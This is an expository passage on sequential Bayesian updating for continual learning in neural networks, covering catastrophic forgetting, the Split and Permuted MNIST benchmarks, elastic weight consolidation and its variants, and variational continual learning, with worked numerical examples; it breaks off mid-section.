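# Sequential Bayesian updating for continual learning in neural networks

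## Learning tasks in sequence, and what Bayes' rule says about it

Continual learning is the problem of training one model on a series of tasks so that it ends up good at all of them, even though the data from earlier tasks are no longer freely available. Neural networks are bad at this because training on something new tends to make them quickly lose almost everything they could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sequential Bayesian updating is one proposed remedy. It treats the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as uncertain quantities and tracks how precisely past data determine each one. New data can then change the weights that are still uncertain much more than those that past data have largely determined.

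According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), training a network on only the new data does not work, and even continuing to train it on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically on all the data, despite the computing cost.

### What forgetting looks like

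MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair at a time. They then tested it on all ten digits, and it classified 19.89% correctly, compared with 98.17% for the same network trained on all ten together. Each pair counts for a fifth of the average, so a network that recognised the last pair and got every earlier digit wrong would score almost exactly the same as the network trained in sequence.

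The 98.17% result shows that some setting of the weights handles all ten digits, so the network's size does not explain the 19.89%. Training in sequence fails to find such a setting, or to stay near it, because each step lowers the loss (the measure of error) on the current pair only, and that loss does not measure errors on the other pairs.

In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made while learning a new task would have effects on old tasks that mostly cancelled out. Three years later McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one, then to add two, and after a single round of training on the second set of sums it could no longer answer the first. They called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less under similar conditions.

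Forgetting has persisted through several generations of networks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites reports of it in image classification, reinforcement learning and large language models. The paper also cautions that a drop in accuracy need not mean the knowledge is gone, because a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, sometimes restores the ability. The digit experiment above measures only performance, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge was lost.

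Preventing forgetting can also do more harm than the forgetting itself. A network whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it also can't learn. This tension is usually called the stability–plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is the network's remaining ability to learn new things. Average accuracy can hide the problem, because a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed. Researchers therefore often report backward transfer as well, which *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) defines as the accuracy on each earlier task at the end of the sequence minus the accuracy on it just after the network learned it, averaged over those tasks. A large negative number means heavy forgetting.

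### Three kinds of task sequence

How hard a sequence is depends heavily on what the network has to work out at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task an example belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told, but it does not need to be, because every task has the same possible answers, as when a network learns to recognise the same objects indoors and then outdoors. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the network must tell all of them apart, including classes that never appeared together in training. This is difficult in Adel's example, where a network learns to distinguish handwritten 1s from 2s, later learns 7s from 8s, and then has to separate 1s from 7s without having trained on the two together.

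The scenarios usually use different output layers, or heads. A single-headed network uses one set of output units for all tasks. A multi-headed network has a separate set for each task on top of shared lower layers. Because the task label selects which set to use, multi-headed networks are in practice limited to the task-incremental scenario.

Two benchmarks recur in this literature. Split MNIST is the five-pair sequence described above. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but rearranges the pixels in a fixed random order for each task, so each task is as hard as the original and needs a different solution. Permuted MNIST is used less now because it is considered too artificial, but many of the results on Bayesian methods rely on it. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) showed that either benchmark can fit any of the three scenarios if only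 the question put to the network is changed. The table gives the 2022 accuracies for Split MNIST with no protection against forgetting.

| Scenario | Question in Split MNIST | Question in permuted MNIST | Split MNIST, trained in sequence | Split MNIST, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the pair, which of its two digits? | Given the permutation, which digit? | 84.32% | 99.67% |
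| Domain-incremental | Pair unknown: first or second member of its pair? | Permutation unknown: which digit? | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | Which digit, and which permutation? | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The middle row's result is weaker than it looks, because guessing gives 50% there and a network that masters the last pair and guesses on the other four would score about 60%. Forgetting is milder in the top row because each old head keeps its weights while later tasks train, and only the shared layers change. It is easy to eliminate forgetting in that scenario by training a separate small network for each pair; five such networks reached 99.57%. Good results on task-incremental problems alone are therefore weak evidence for a method unless they beat this baseline.

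### Bayes' rule across tasks

Write θ for all the weights of the network together, D₁ for the data of the first task and D₂ for the data of the second. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D₁|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the correct labels in D₁, and its negative logarithm is the loss that ordinary training minimises. The posterior p(θ|D₁) is the distribution over the weights after taking account of D₁. Bayes' rule connects them:

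p(θ|D₁) ∝ p(D₁|θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and it leaves out a constant that does not depend on θ. With both datasets in hand, the same rule gives

p(θ|D₁,D₂) ∝ p(D₁,D₂|θ) p(θ)

Now suppose that the two datasets are independent of each other once θ is known. The joint likelihood then splits into two factors:

p(θ|D₁,D₂) ∝ p(D₂|θ) p(D₁|θ) p(θ)

The last two factors are, up to a constant, the posterior from the first task. Putting it in their place yields

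p(θ|D₁,D₂) ∝ p(D₂|θ) p(θ|D₁)

This is Bayes' rule for the second task, with the posterior from the first task as the prior. D₁ enters only through p(θ|D₁), so a learner that keeps this distribution can discard the old data. The same step applies to each later task, and after T tasks the posterior is proportional to p(θ) multiplied by all T likelihoods.

That product implies that exact sequential updating gives the same posterior as joint training on all the data at once, so in principle the learner loses nothing by seeing the tasks one at a time. The order of the tasks also makes no difference, because factors can be multiplied in any order. On Split MNIST, a network that could follow the rule exactly would therefore match Bayesian training on all ten digits together, including any compromises that joint training has to make between tasks.

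The tasks are assumed to be independent only given θ. While θ is unknown, D₁ is evidence about θ, and therefore about what D₂ will look like. If the tasks were independent outright, learning the first could not help with the second. The omitted constant is therefore p(D₂|D₁), not p(D₂), as the best-known paper on the subject has it. Huszár (2017) corrected this small error in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. The error doesn't affect the method, because the constant plays no part in finding the best weights.

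The other assumption is that one θ accounts for every dataset, with the same network, the same weights and the same way of turning outputs into probabilities. If no such θ exists, the rule still returns an answer, but it may be a poor compromise. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) argue that domain-incremental and class-incremental learning fit the rule, but that task-incremental learning does not, because the rule doesn't use a task label at prediction time. That seems too strict. In *Variational Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) combine the shared weights and all the heads into one θ, and the head of a task not yet seen keeps its prior. The task label then counts as part of the input, and the derivation still holds. Kessler and colleagues are right, though, that a good score from a multi-headed network is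 weak evidence of how well the posterior worked, since separate heads protect old tasks by themselves.

### A two-weight example

The rule becomes concrete when every distribution is Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, measures how firmly the data have fixed a weight. It is also the curvature of the negative log-probability, so the more firmly a weight is fixed, the more steeply that curve rises on either side of the mean. When two Gaussians are multiplied, their precisions add, and the new mean is the average of the two old means weighted by precision.

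Suppose a model has two weights that do not interact. After the earlier tasks, both have mean 0, but the first has precision 100 and the second has precision 1. The new task's likelihood for each weight peaks at 1, with precision 10.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old mean | 0 | 0 |
| Old precision | 100 | 1 |
| Precision of the new task's evidence | 10 | 10 |
| New posterior precision | 110 | 11 |
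| New posterior variance | 1/110 | 1/11 |
| Gradient of the new loss at the old mean | −10 | −10 |
| New mean | 10/110 = 0.09 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

The second weight moves almost all the way to 1, while the first barely moves. Yet the new task's loss is the same function of each weight w, ½ × 10 × (w − 1)², and its gradient (slope) at the old mean of 0 is −10 for both. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, the same for every weight, and steps in the opposite direction, so it would move both weights equally and eventually bring both to 1.

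The old tasks' loss, measured from its lowest point, is ½ × 100 × w² for the first weight plus ½ × 1 × w² for the second. Setting both weights to 1 raises this loss to 50.5 and brings the new task's loss to zero. If both weights stay at 0, the old tasks' loss is zero and the new task's is 10. The Bayesian answer gives a loss of about 0.8 on the old tasks and 4.2 on the new one, and no other setting of the two weights has a lower total than this 5.0. Most of that total is the new task's loss from the first weight, which stays near 0 because moving it further would sharply raise the old tasks' loss.

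The last rows of the table contain the idea on which much of the later work builds. Each weight's move equals its new posterior variance multiplied by the gradient, with the sign reversed: 1/110 × 10 = 0.09 for the first and 1/11 × 10 = 0.91 for the second. In general, let a weight have old mean m and old precision a, and let the new task have precision b and its lowest loss at y. The new mean is (am + by)/(a + b), so the move away from m is

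b(y − m)/(a + b) = −[1/(a + b)] × b(m − y)

Here 1/(a + b) is the new variance and b(m − y) is the gradient at m. The variance takes the place of the learning rate in gradient descent, except that each weight has its own rate.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They wrote that using the old posterior as the prior allows "fast learning rates on parameters that are poorly constrained" by earlier tasks, and slow learning rates on the parameters that matter most to those tasks.

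Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, derive a companion form of this update for Gaussian approximations in general. The new mean equals the old mean minus the old covariance times the gradient, which here is averaged over the new posterior. (The covariance is the matrix that holds each weight's variance and the ways the weights vary together.) In the example, the gradient at the new means is −9.09 for the first weight and −0.91 for the second. Multiplying by the old variances, 1/100 and 1, and reversing the sign gives 0.09 and 0.91 again. Because the gradient that determines the new posterior also depends on it, Zeno and colleagues solve the equation by iteration.

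Two recent papers reach the same interpretation through different derivations. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, derive an update in which the weight's variance takes the place of the usual learning rate. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) derives learning rules from a general account of optimisation and finds an effective learning rate proportional to each weight's variance.

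These learning rates fall as data arrive. Suppose the new task's data come in ten equal batches, each contributing precision 1. The second weight starts with precision 1, so the first batch raises its precision to 2 and moves its mean half the distance to 1. The next batch moves the mean a third of the remaining distance, the one after that a quarter, and after ten batches the mean is 10/11, the same as after the single large update. Over the ten batches, the second weight's learning rate falls from 1/2 to 1/11, while the first weight's falls only from 1/101 to 1/110. The exact rule only adds precision, so each weight in this model becomes steadily harder to move. This is correct for a fixed set of tasks, but it raises a concern about plasticity over an endless stream. Bonnet and colleagues add that a learner becomes increasingly overconfident if it sees the same dataset repeatedly and counts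 it as new each time.

### Why networks need approximations

The example works because a few numbers fully describe a Gaussian posterior. Multiplying it by another Gaussian gives a Gaussian again, so the summary never grows. A neural network's posterior has no comparable summary, because the network's output depends non-linearly on its weights. The only general way to write p(θ|D₁) exactly is as the prior times the likelihood of every example in D₁, and evaluating that expression requires the old data, which the learner was supposed to do without.

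The posterior's shape also makes it hard to represent. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function that a network computes unchanged. Every good setting of the weights therefore has an enormous number of equivalent copies, and an accurate posterior would have a peak at each. Approximating just one peak with a Gaussian is simpler, but the full covariance matrix is very large. The small network in the digit experiment, with two hidden layers of 400 units each, has about 478,000 weights, so its covariance matrix would have some 114 billion distinct entries.

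So all practical methods replace the posterior with a simpler approximation, which then serves as the prior for the next task. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each round approximates the result of an earlier approximation, so errors may accumulate until the network forgets earlier tasks. Better approximations are hard to find even for very small networks. Kessler and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with ten hidden units using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that many regard as the gold standard, and fitted a flexible density to the samples to serve as the next prior. The network still forgot, which they attributed to the fitted density assigning too little probability to regions of weight space that the next task needed.

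Researchers disagree about how to respond to this gap between the rule and what a computer can run. Some follow Kirkpatrick and colleagues in keeping a crude Gaussian posterior and using it to penalise changes to the weights. Others drop the penalty and use each weight's variance to scale its steps directly. Sceptics accept that such penalties help, but think they work because they measure how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight, with Bayesian inference contributing little. Still others think that weights are the wrong thing to protect, so they hold the network's outputs steady on chosen inputs or use replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Experiments can at least partly settle some of the factual disagreements between these groups. One is whether the known failures come from poor approximations or from the rule itself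 when the model is misspecified, meaning that no single θ fits all the tasks. Another is whether a learner of limited size does better to forget some things on purpose, which the exact rule never does. It is also unclear whether protecting individual weights is still worth the trouble in large pretrained models, because most of the evidence comes from networks of the size used for handwritten digits.

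## The case for a penalty built from the old posterior

A neural network usually has far more weights than any one task requires, so many settings of the weights perform equally well. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reason that if task B has many solutions, one of them probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. A learner can look for this nearby solution by training on B while staying in the region where the error on A is low.

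The region of weights that work well for task A extends much further in some directions than in others, because some weights can change a lot before performance on A suffers and others can hardly change at all. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore picture a spring tying each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to A. Bayes' rule gives a way to set the stiffness, since the posterior p(θ|D_A) reflects how quickly A's loss would rise if a given weight moved.

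Closeness also helps because EWC approximates the posterior by its shape near the old weights, and the approximation gets worse with distance. If a good solution for B lies nearby, the learner never has to rely on the approximation where it is bad. The argument should therefore work best for large networks and for tasks that resemble each other.

### From the posterior to the penalty

Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule for the second task turns its product into a sum:

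−log p(θ|D_A,D_B) = L_B(θ) − log p(θ|D_A) + constant

Here L_B(θ) is the ordinary training loss on task B, which is easy to compute. The other term is hard to compute, so EWC simplifies it in four steps. Huszár explains these steps in more detail than the original paper does.

The first step uses the fact that training on A has already found weights θ_A* that minimise −log p(θ|D_A), at least locally. The slope at a minimum is zero. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at one point, therefore has no linear term there:

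−log p(θ|D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A*)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A*) + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at θ_A*. Its diagonal entries measure the curvature along each weight, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, so this step replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has mean θ_A* and precision H. This is the Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992.

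The second step avoids computing the Hessian. If the network predicts task A's labels almost perfectly, then

H ≈ N_A F + the curvature of the original prior

where N_A is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood with labels drawn from the model. (As a full matrix, F also averages the products of different weights' gradients.) The factor N_A appears because F is an average over examples while the loss is a sum. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose F because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and never gives a negative curvature. With a negative curvature, the penalty would reward a weight for moving away from its old value. There are several ways to estimate F, and the choice affects the results. EWC also leaves out the original prior, which in Huszár's version adds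 the same constant to every weight's importance.

The third step drops the off-diagonal entries of F. This leaves one number per weight, but it treats the weights as if they were independent.

The last step replaces N_A with a strength λ that the experimenter tunes. The Laplace approximation becomes exact, under some conditions, as the amount of data goes to infinity. With finite data, Huszár notes, it tends to make the posterior too narrow, and λ gives the experimenter some control over this. The result is the EWC loss:

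L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

The sum is a quadratic penalty in which Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. In the earlier two-weight example, λFᵢ would be 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the penalty would equal the old tasks' loss exactly. In a real network, the penalty approximates that loss only near θ_A*, so minimising the total approximates training on both tasks at once.

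The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train on task A in the usual way and keep a copy of the final weights.
2. Go through A's data once more. For each example, draw a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, compute the gradient of that label's log-probability, and square it for each weight. The averages of these squares are the Fᵢ.
3. Discard A's data.
4. Train on task B, starting from A's weights, with the penalty added to the loss.
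5. Repeat the second step with B's data at the new weights, and add a further penalty before training on task C.

The penalty pulls weight i back toward its old value with a force of λFᵢ times its distance from that value. At the start of task B that distance is zero, so the first training step is the same as it would be without the penalty.

Quadratic penalties of this sort are older than EWC. A 2002 method by French and Chater recomputed the curvature at every sample, which made it slow. ELLA, a 2013 method, had to invert matrices with as many rows as the model had parameters, and people mostly used it for linear and logistic regression. EWC's computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights and training examples, which made the idea practical for deep networks.

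### The digit and Atari experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tried the penalty on permuted MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units trained for 20 passes through the data on each of three permutations. They compared EWC with plain gradient descent and with L2 regularisation towards the old weights, which penalises changes to all weights equally. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first permutation dropped sharply when training on the second began, and fell further with the third. L2 regularisation slowed the forgetting, but it constrained unimportant weights as strongly as important ones, so the network could not learn the second permutation properly. With EWC, the network learned the new permutations and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

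The uniform penalty is the more informative comparison because it also keeps the network near its old weights, so nearness alone cannot explain why EWC did better. EWC's advantage must come from penalizing changes to some weights more than others, but this doesn't show that its importance values work because they approximate a posterior.

Kirkpatrick's team also compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on a longer sequence of permutations. Earlier attempts with dropout and similar standard techniques had given reasonable results on at most two permutations. The team searched 50 random hyperparameter settings and stopped training on a permutation early if the validation error, measured on all permutations so far, kept rising. Dropout still failed with more tasks, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly. The stopping rule uses held-out data from earlier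 tasks, which a continual learner would not normally have, but the team used it to give dropout the best possible chance, so it probably does not explain EWC's lead.

The same paper also tested whether EWC assigns a separate part of the network to each task. In a network with six hidden layers, it used the Fisher information to measure how much the weights important to two tasks overlapped in each layer. When the permutation changed only an 8-by-8 square at the centre of the image, the tasks relied on similar weights in every layer. When it covered a 26-by-26 square, almost the whole image, the early layers used largely different weights for the two tasks, but the layers near the output still overlapped. This fits the argument from surplus weights. New input patterns took up spare capacity, and both tasks could share the later layers because the ten possible answers had not changed.

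The Atari experiments were much more demanding. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a video game by trial and error, estimating the future score that each joystick action will lead to. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew sets of ten games from 19 that a DQN can learn to play at human level within 50 million frames when trained on one game alone. The agent played one game at a time for long periods, in random order, and returned to each game several times. The researchers scaled each game's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, capped it at 1, and added up the ten scores. The results are averages over ten sets of games, with four random seeds per set.

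Without EWC, the agent's total score stayed below 1 out of 10, and it never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, but it did not match ten separately trained DQNs, which should come close to the maximum of 10 because of how Kirkpatrick's team chose the games. The team suspected that the Fisher information had underestimated the importance of some weights, and they found some support for this by adding noise to the weights.

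The penalty was only one part of the Atari system. The network had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN, plus a small set of extra parameters for each game. The system also kept a separate store of recent experience for each game. A second model inferred which game was on the screen, though telling the agent which game it was playing helped only modestly. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it, and the advantage over plain training emerged when the agent returned to protected games. The experiment is therefore good evidence that EWC helps within a system designed around it, but weaker evidence about the effect of the penalty on its own.

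### A replication in 2025

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. Over three permutations, EWC again forgot less than either plain training or a uniform penalty, though it learned new tasks slightly less well. But its accuracies were lower than in the original paper. They suggest that differences in tuning, architecture or computing resources may explain the gap, and they question whether the near-perfect original results depended on undisclosed training tricks.

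Their longer runs weaken the original result further. When they trained on ten permutations for ten passes each, the first task was the only one on which EWC clearly beat plain training, because plain training forgot little on this benchmark. EWC was better on more of the tasks when each task was the same digits rotated by a different angle, from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. When they tried the original stopping rule, it ended training on most tasks after effectively two passes, because the validation error rose as soon as the network began to forget. Such short training gives the network less opportunity to forget the other tasks.

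The uniform penalty also behaved differently in the replication. In the original experiment, it was strong enough to protect the first permutation and block learning of the second. In the replicators' runs with dropout, accuracy on the first task fell significantly under this penalty, as it did with plain training. They used a strength of about 0.01 because larger values sometimes made the loss diverge, and this may have been too weak for a fair test. A convincing comparison would plot forgetting against new learning for the uniform penalty over a range of strengths.

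The divergence is caused by overshooting, which affects EWC as well. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent on the penalty alone multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by 1 − ηλFᵢ. If ηλFᵢ is more than 2, the weight overshoots its old value by a larger amount each time. The most important weights therefore limit how strong the penalty can be at a given learning rate, and the replicators saw EWC's loss diverge when λ was very high.

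### One penalty or one for each task

The derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions for both A and B, and suggested doing this with two separate penalties. Huszár objected that separate penalties count the early tasks twice. The network learned B under a penalty for moving away from A's weights, so B's final weights already reflect task A. Penalising distance from both sets of weights therefore lets A's data influence the result through both penalties.

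Applying the Laplace approximation a second time gives a different answer. After task B, the learner should expand the whole approximate posterior around θ_B*, the latest weights. The curvatures add, and only one penalty remains:

L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ*_B,ᵢ)²

For example, a model with a single weight θ might be trained on three tasks whose losses are ½θ², ½(θ − 3)² and ½(θ − 6)². Each loss has a curvature of 1, and the minima are at 0, 3 and 6. Joint training on all three tasks would settle at the average of the minima, 3.

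| | One running penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after task A | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after task B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Penalty during task C | Strength 2, anchored at 1.5 | Strength 1 at 0 and strength 1 at 1.5 |
| Weight after task C | (2 × 1.5 + 6)/3 = 3 | (0 + 1.5 + 6)/3 = 2.5 |

After task B, the weight is at 1.5, where A's loss pulls it towards 0 and B's loss pulls it towards 3 with equal force. These forces cancel, so the running penalty is correctly flat at that point. Separate penalties keep A's pull but lose B's, because B's penalty has its minimum at 1.5 and exerts no force there. They therefore end at 2.5, an average of the three tasks' minima in which A counts for one half, B for one sixth and C for one third, when each should count for a third. Their result also depends on the order of the tasks. If the order is reversed, separate penalties end at 3.5, while the running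 penalty still ends at 3.

Separate penalties can give the right answer with different anchors. Huszár derives a correction that, in this example, puts B's anchor at (2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 3, the minimum of B's own loss. This version is useful when an old dataset becomes available again, because the learner can remove that dataset's penalty and compute a better one.

The EWC team published a reply in 2018, "The Elastic Weight Consolidation Penalty is Empirically Valid", and went on adding a penalty for each new task. Good results do not refute the objection, because tuning can hide the bias by giving later tasks a larger λ, as Huszár had already pointed out. In the example, setting A's strength to 0 and B's to 2 during task C turns the separate penalties into the running one.

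Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) compared the two approaches directly in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. On a sequence of 50 permutations of MNIST, with the best settings for each method, the single running penalty kept accuracy higher than separate penalties did, and the difference was largest with the diagonal approximation. This supports Huszár on long sequences. Separate penalties remained in use, however, and the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues defined EWC with a separate penalty for each earlier task. Published results for "EWC" may therefore come from either version.

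### Online EWC

Separate penalties also need more storage and computation with every task. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, wanted a method whose cost stays constant, and adopted the single penalty in a form they called online EWC. It keeps one copy of the latest weights and one running total of the Fisher information:

penalty for task k = ½ Σᵢ γF*ₖ₋₁,ᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₖ₋₁,ᵢ)²

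F*ₖ = γF*ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ

F* is the running total, and γ is a number below 1 that gradually reduces the influence of older tasks. If γ and every λ were 1, this would be Huszár's single penalty without the original prior. The learner has to detect when the task changes, but it doesn't need to identify which task it is on.

In the larger system that gives the paper its title, one network learns each new task without any penalty. A second network, the knowledge base, then learns to reproduce the first one's outputs while online EWC protects what it learned from earlier tasks. Learning a new task therefore doesn't compete with protecting old ones during the first phase, though the knowledge base still needs enough capacity for every task.

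Schwarz and colleagues had doubts about the single penalty even as they adopted it. They noted that Huszár had run no experiments and that the effect of moving the anchor was unclear in a nonlinear network. They expected the network to remember older tasks less well, because nothing pulls it back towards the weights it had after those tasks, and reported seeing this. In the one-weight example, the pull towards the old weights must be dropped because task B's pull cancels it. But the pulls cancel only if training on B has reached a true minimum and B's loss is close to quadratic around it. Real networks often meet neither condition, so separate penalties may sometimes help by compensating for a poor approximation, even though they count early tasks too heavily.

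The running total also adds up curvatures that the learner measured at different weights. Strictly, the learner should recompute every earlier task's Fisher information at the latest weights, which would require the old data. Ritter and colleagues tested a version of their method that does this between tasks. It performed about as well as the version without recomputation on the 50 permutations, so outdated curvature does not seem to be a serious problem there.

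In online EWC, Schwarz and colleagues also normalise each task's Fisher information before adding it to the total, so that every task gets similar protection. The size of the Fisher information can vary between tasks for reasons unrelated to their importance. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent that almost always picks the same action in a given situation tends to have a larger Fisher information than one that varies its actions, because small weight changes alter its behaviour more. Plain EWC would therefore protect the first agent's task more strongly.

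### Keeping the interactions between weights

Online EWC still uses a diagonal approximation, which ignores interactions between weights. If two weights feed into the same unit, raising one and lowering the other may leave the output almost unchanged, but a diagonal penalty counts both changes in full. Ritter and colleagues account for interactions within each layer but ignore those between layers.

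To do so they use a property of the Hessian. For a single training example, the block of the Hessian that belongs to one layer is the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, meaning that every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other. The first matrix, Q, comes from the layer's inputs. The second, G, is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. For a whole dataset, the method averages Q and G separately and takes the product of the averages, which would be exact only if the two were independent. If ΔW is the change in the layer's weight matrix since the last task, the penalty from one earlier task is

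½ Σᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ (G ΔW Q)ᵢⱼ

Each entry of G ΔW Q combines changes to many weights in the layer, so changes that cancel each other out add little to the penalty. In practice, as with EWC, the Fisher information replaces the Hessian so that the curvature is never negative.

Q and G take far less storage than a full Hessian. A layer that connects 400 units to 400 others has 160,000 weights, so its block of the Hessian has 25.6 billion entries, while Q and G have 160,000 each. The table shows what each method would store for such a layer after ten tasks, excluding the weights in current use.

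| Method | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| EWC with separate penalties | Old weights and diagonal Fisher for every task | 3.2 million |
| Online EWC | Latest anchor weights and one running diagonal | 320,000 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | Latest anchor weights, and Q and G for every task | 3.36 million |
| Laplace with the layer's full Hessian | Latest anchor weights and one running matrix | 25.6 billion |

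The Kronecker-factored method has to store Q and G for every task because a sum of Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product. Adding up the Qs and the Gs separately would keep storage constant but introduce another approximation. Computing the two factors after each task takes about as much computation as one extra pass through the data. The penalty requires two matrix multiplications per layer at every training step, so its computation grows with the cube of the layer's width, compared with the square for a diagonal penalty.

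On the 50 permutations, this method reached an average accuracy of over 90% with only 100 units in each of its two hidden layers, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the data jointly. Changing from a diagonal to a Kronecker-factored penalty made much more difference than changing from separate penalties to a single one. Ritter and colleagues found a value of λ at which the network with the Kronecker-factored penalty did about equally well on the first and the latest permutation, but they found no such value for the diagonal penalty. They point out that earlier successes with diagonal penalties involved fewer tasks and much larger networks. Based on the argument from surplus weights, we would expect the least trouble under those conditions.

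A similar pattern appeared on five image datasets learned in sequence, from MNIST to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The diagonal version mostly retained what it had learned from the first three datasets but had difficulty learning the fifth, while the Kronecker-factored version did well on all five. However, each dataset had its own output head, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. When the network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 with a single ten-way output, the Kronecker-factored version did only slightly better than the diagonal one.

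Ritter and colleagues apply λ directly to the curvature of each task's loss, where an accurate Laplace approximation would make the best value 1. The best value they found for the 50 permutations was 3, so the approximate posterior was too wide, the opposite of the error Huszár had warned about. The two-part digit task needed an even stronger penalty, especially with the diagonal version. The Lausanne group used values of 10,000 and 20,000 in their final comparisons. If their code averaged the new task's loss over examples, as is usual, the derivation would give a λ of 1 for tasks of equal size. Part of that gap may come from how the code scales the Fisher information, since squaring gradients after averaging them over a batch gives much smaller numbers than squaring them one example at a time.

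## The case for letting each weight's uncertainty set its learning rate

EWC and similar methods train a single value for each weight and use the posterior only as a penalty. Other methods store a mean and a variance for each weight and update both during training. The variance measures how tightly past data constrain the weight, and in several of these methods it also sets the weight's learning rate.

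### Variational continual learning

Nguyen and colleagues took this approach in variational continual learning (VCL). VCL replaces the true posterior with the closest distribution q from a simple family, in which every weight has its own independent Gaussian. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. On task t, training maximises

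E[log p(D_t|θ)] − KL(q ‖ q_{t−1})

where q_{t−1} is the distribution left over from the earlier tasks. The first term is the average log-probability of the correct labels when the weights come at random from q. The KL term keeps q close to its predecessor. For one weight with old mean m, old variance v, new mean μ and new variance σ², it equals

½[(μ − m)²/v + σ²/v − 1 − log(σ²/v)]

The part containing μ is EWC's quadratic penalty, with 1/v as the importance. The rest is smallest when the variance stays where it was.

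Each training step draws the weight as μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the new task's loss has curvature b, this randomness adds ½bσ² to the average loss, so training narrows q where the curvature is high. Minimizing the sum of this added loss and the KL term gives 1/σ² = 1/v + b, the same addition of precisions as in the two-weight example. In a real network the curvature changes with the weights' values, and VCL averages it over q, while EWC measures it at a single point.

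On ten permutations of MNIST, a single-headed network trained with VCL averaged 90% accuracy, against 84% for EWC and 86% for synaptic intelligence (SI). SI is a penalty method that estimates each weight's importance from its path during training. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for EWC and SI, whereas VCL's objective has no penalty strength to tune. On Split MNIST with separate heads, VCL averaged 97.0%, SI 98.9% and EWC 63.1%.

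That last figure is probably a poor baseline. *Uncertainty-Guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.78% for EWC on the same five pairs. In its comparison on ten permutations, VCL scored 88.8% and EWC 88.2%. VCL's lead over a well-tuned diagonal penalty may therefore be small. Avoiding the tuning is still useful, because a continual learner may have no validation data from future tasks.

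Because each round approximates an earlier approximation, Nguyen and colleagues added a safeguard. They set aside some examples from each task, called a coreset, and kept them out of the distribution that passes from task to task. Just before making predictions, the learner updates a copy of that distribution on the coreset. Adel points out that this scheme counts no example twice. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93% with 200 examples per permutation, and to 95.5% with 5,000. Training on the small coresets alone worked poorly, so the stored distribution still contributed a great deal.

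### Online EWC as a limiting case

VCL and online EWC look like different methods, but one turns into the other. Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, multiply the KL term by a number β between 0 and 1. The best precision for each weight is then

new precision = old precision + (average curvature under q)/β

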